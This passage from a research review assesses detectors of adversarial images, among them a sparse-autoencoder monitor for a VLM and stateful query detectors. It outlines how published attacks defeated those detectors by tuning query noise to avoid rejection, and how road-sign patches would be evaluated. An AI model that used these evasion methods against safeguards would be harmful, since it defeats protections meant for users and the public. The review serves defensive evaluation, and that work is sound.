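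*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does not test its detector, SAEgis, against attacks designed to evade it. SAEgis monitors a model that answers questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds another network's internal values from a few active features, in this case 64 out of 32,768. SAEgis selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones, and raises an alarm if a new image activates unusually many of them. It sets the alarm threshold using only clean images, with a target false positive rate of 2%.

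The version that combines three layers caught 97% of attacked images on average when the image type and the attack matched those used in set-up. It caught 96% when the image type changed, for example from everyday photographs to medical images. However, the false positive rate did not stay near 2%. In one test, a detector whose features and threshold came from medical images caught all 100 attacked photographs but also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean ones (a precision of 81.9%).

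The attackers in these tests knew nothing about SAEgis. An informed attacker could try to mislead the model while keeping the 256 features inactive, and these results don't show how hard that would be.

The next table puts the six detectors side by side. It is not a ranking, because the budgets, attacks and measures differ.

| Detector | Non-adaptive result | False positive rate | Adaptive result | Was the adaptive test strong? |
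|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | AUROC 0.95–1.00 | 5% | At most 6% of attacks succeeded at 16/255 | Doubtful: smaller budgets worked better |
| RLT | AUROC 0.96–1.00 on CIFAR-10 | 5% | 66–79% of attacks succeeded at 8/255 | Fairly strong, but higher weights are untested |
| Verifier | Not reported | 5.1–5.6% | 51–58% of attacked images accepted at 8/255 | Fairly strong for L∞ changes |
| *GraphRectify* | Not reported | Not reported | AUROC 0.88 at 8/255 | Doubtful: more steps did less damage |
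| Response profiles | AUROC 0.91–1.00 | Not reported for adaptive attacks | AUROC 0.77–0.86 | Probably weak, with settings unspecified |
| SAEgis | 97% caught on average | 2% target | None | No adaptive test |

### Watching for repeated, similar queries

Some attackers have no copy of the classifier and can only send images to an online service. They can still work out how to change an image to fool the classifier by sending many slightly different versions and observing the outputs. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and looks for such a series, instead of checking each image alone.

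*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a detector that compares each query with earlier ones from the same account. A network trained to give similar-looking images similar outputs converts each image into a short list of numbers. The detector finds the earlier lists closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average is too small, the service closes the account. The detector's success therefore depends on how many accounts an attacker has to open, each of which might require a phone number or a credit card.

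They set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or about 50, would raise an alarm if one user sent them all in random order. They note that some earlier detectors used a rate of about 5%. Even at 0.1%, an innocent user who sent that many images could lose their account, because a single alarm can close it.

*Blacklight* (2020) compares queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds an image's pixel values, converts segments of the image into short codes and looks for earlier images with many of the same codes. If it finds one, the service refuses to answer. Its designers reported that every attack they tried failed. They also estimated that an attack that paused until each daily reset of the detector's memory would take about three years. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box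 Attacks* (2023) describes similar defences against model stealing, in which an attacker uses a service's answers to build a copy of its classifier.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then defeated four stateful defences, including both of these. Their method exploits the information that a rejection gives the attacker. Suppose an attack estimates a gradient by adding random noise to an image. Too little noise makes the queries so similar that the service rejects them, but too much makes the estimate poor. The attacker first tries different amounts of noise to find one that the service usually accepts, then replaces any query rejected during the attack with a new random one.

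Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks. The best version succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four defences on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. Earlier attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the strongest defence. The attacker did not need to know whether a defence was running, or which one. Feng and colleagues also tried several modified defences, but the success rate stayed high.

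Chen and colleagues suggested closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. The delay also gives the attacker more answers before losing the account.

Later research also found weaknesses in this approach. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an attack that Blacklight never detected, although it detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries only in pairs is unreliable, because innocent images can be very similar and attackers can adjust their queries to stay just outside the threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives security camera stills as an example of innocent images that could cause false alarms.

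The same paper also discusses flagging accounts that send many images for which the classifier's two leading classes are nearly tied, since attackers often search near such ties. But an attacker who has reached one may already be close to a working adversarial example, so the alarm could come too late.

Stateful detection is a poor fit for cars and drones because consecutive camera frames are almost identical and would constantly trigger false alarms. It suits online services better, but even there it cannot detect an attack computed entirely on a substitute model, because the attacker sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues recommend adding a separate defence against such attacks.

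### Patches and altered road signs

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control every pixel that a passing camera records. The pattern has to work after printing, from different distances and angles, and in different light. These requirements rule out many attacks that succeed on image files.

In return, the attacker doesn't have to keep the change faint. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image affects about 154 values. If it shifts each one by half the brightness range, the L2 distance is 6.2, twice the L2 budget in the test of the verifier, and the L∞ distance is 0.5, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. So good results within those budgets aren't evidence that a detector would recognise the sticker. The adaptive tests in this section all used digital changes to image files.

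Stickers could be easier to detect than faint patterns because they are visible and confined to one area. But many harmless signs also have stickers, dirt or graffiti on them. A useful test would include such signs among the clean images, because otherwise it would show only that the detector can find stickers.

A moving camera also gives the detector many chances to catch an attack. A car that sees a sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second captures 90 frames of it. These chances are not independent, because every frame shows the same sticker, and a pattern optimised against the detector could evade it in most of them. If they were independent, a detector that caught 10% of attacked frames would almost certainly raise at least one alarm. False alarms also add up over the 90 frames, and at a false positive rate of 5%, an unaltered sign would cause an average of 4.5.

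An evaluator would therefore need to optimise the patch against both the classifier and the detector, print it and film it from a moving vehicle. They should score whole encounters with a sign rather than single frames. They should also test stickers designed to make the detector reject a sign that the classifier classifies correctly.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

A detector that an expert can defeat may still be worth having if it makes most attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses L if the detector catches it. If a share q of attacks gets through, attacking pays on average when

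q · G > (1 − q) · L

In *Learning to Verify*, the Energy detector let through 99.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, an attack would be worthwhile on average if the gain from getting through were more than 0.7% of the loss from being caught. The verifier let through 57%, which raises that threshold about a hundredfold, to 75%, although most attacks still succeed.

This argument works best when detection has real consequences for the attacker and a single success does little harm. An online service that filters spam images meets both conditions, because it can close accounts, update its classifier and tolerate an occasional failure. If accounts are almost free, though, L is close to zero and the detector deters hardly anyone.

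The calculation also assumes that attackers can learn whether an image gets past the detector only by using it in a real attack. Someone with a copy of the system can test images in private and use only one that works. A detector that catches 43% of attacks in a benchmark then offers little protection in use, because the attacker has already discarded the images it would catch. This testing takes only extra computing time, and attackers can share an image or sticker that works.

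Attacks can also suddenly become easier. The three-year estimate for Blacklight was based on an attacker who waits for the detector's memory to reset, but Feng and colleagues found a way to attack without waiting. AI agents that attack defences for a few dollars each may also reduce the cost of expert labour.

When one failure could kill someone, the added difficulty of attacking a detector is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Deterring nine out of ten attackers would greatly reduce a spam filter's failures, but in a vehicle the tenth attacker could still cause a fatal crash, and may be the one with the most money and the strongest motive. A safety case for such a vehicle should assume that some attacked images will get past the detector, and show that other safeguards, such as a separate distance sensor or a limit on speed, would still prevent serious harm.
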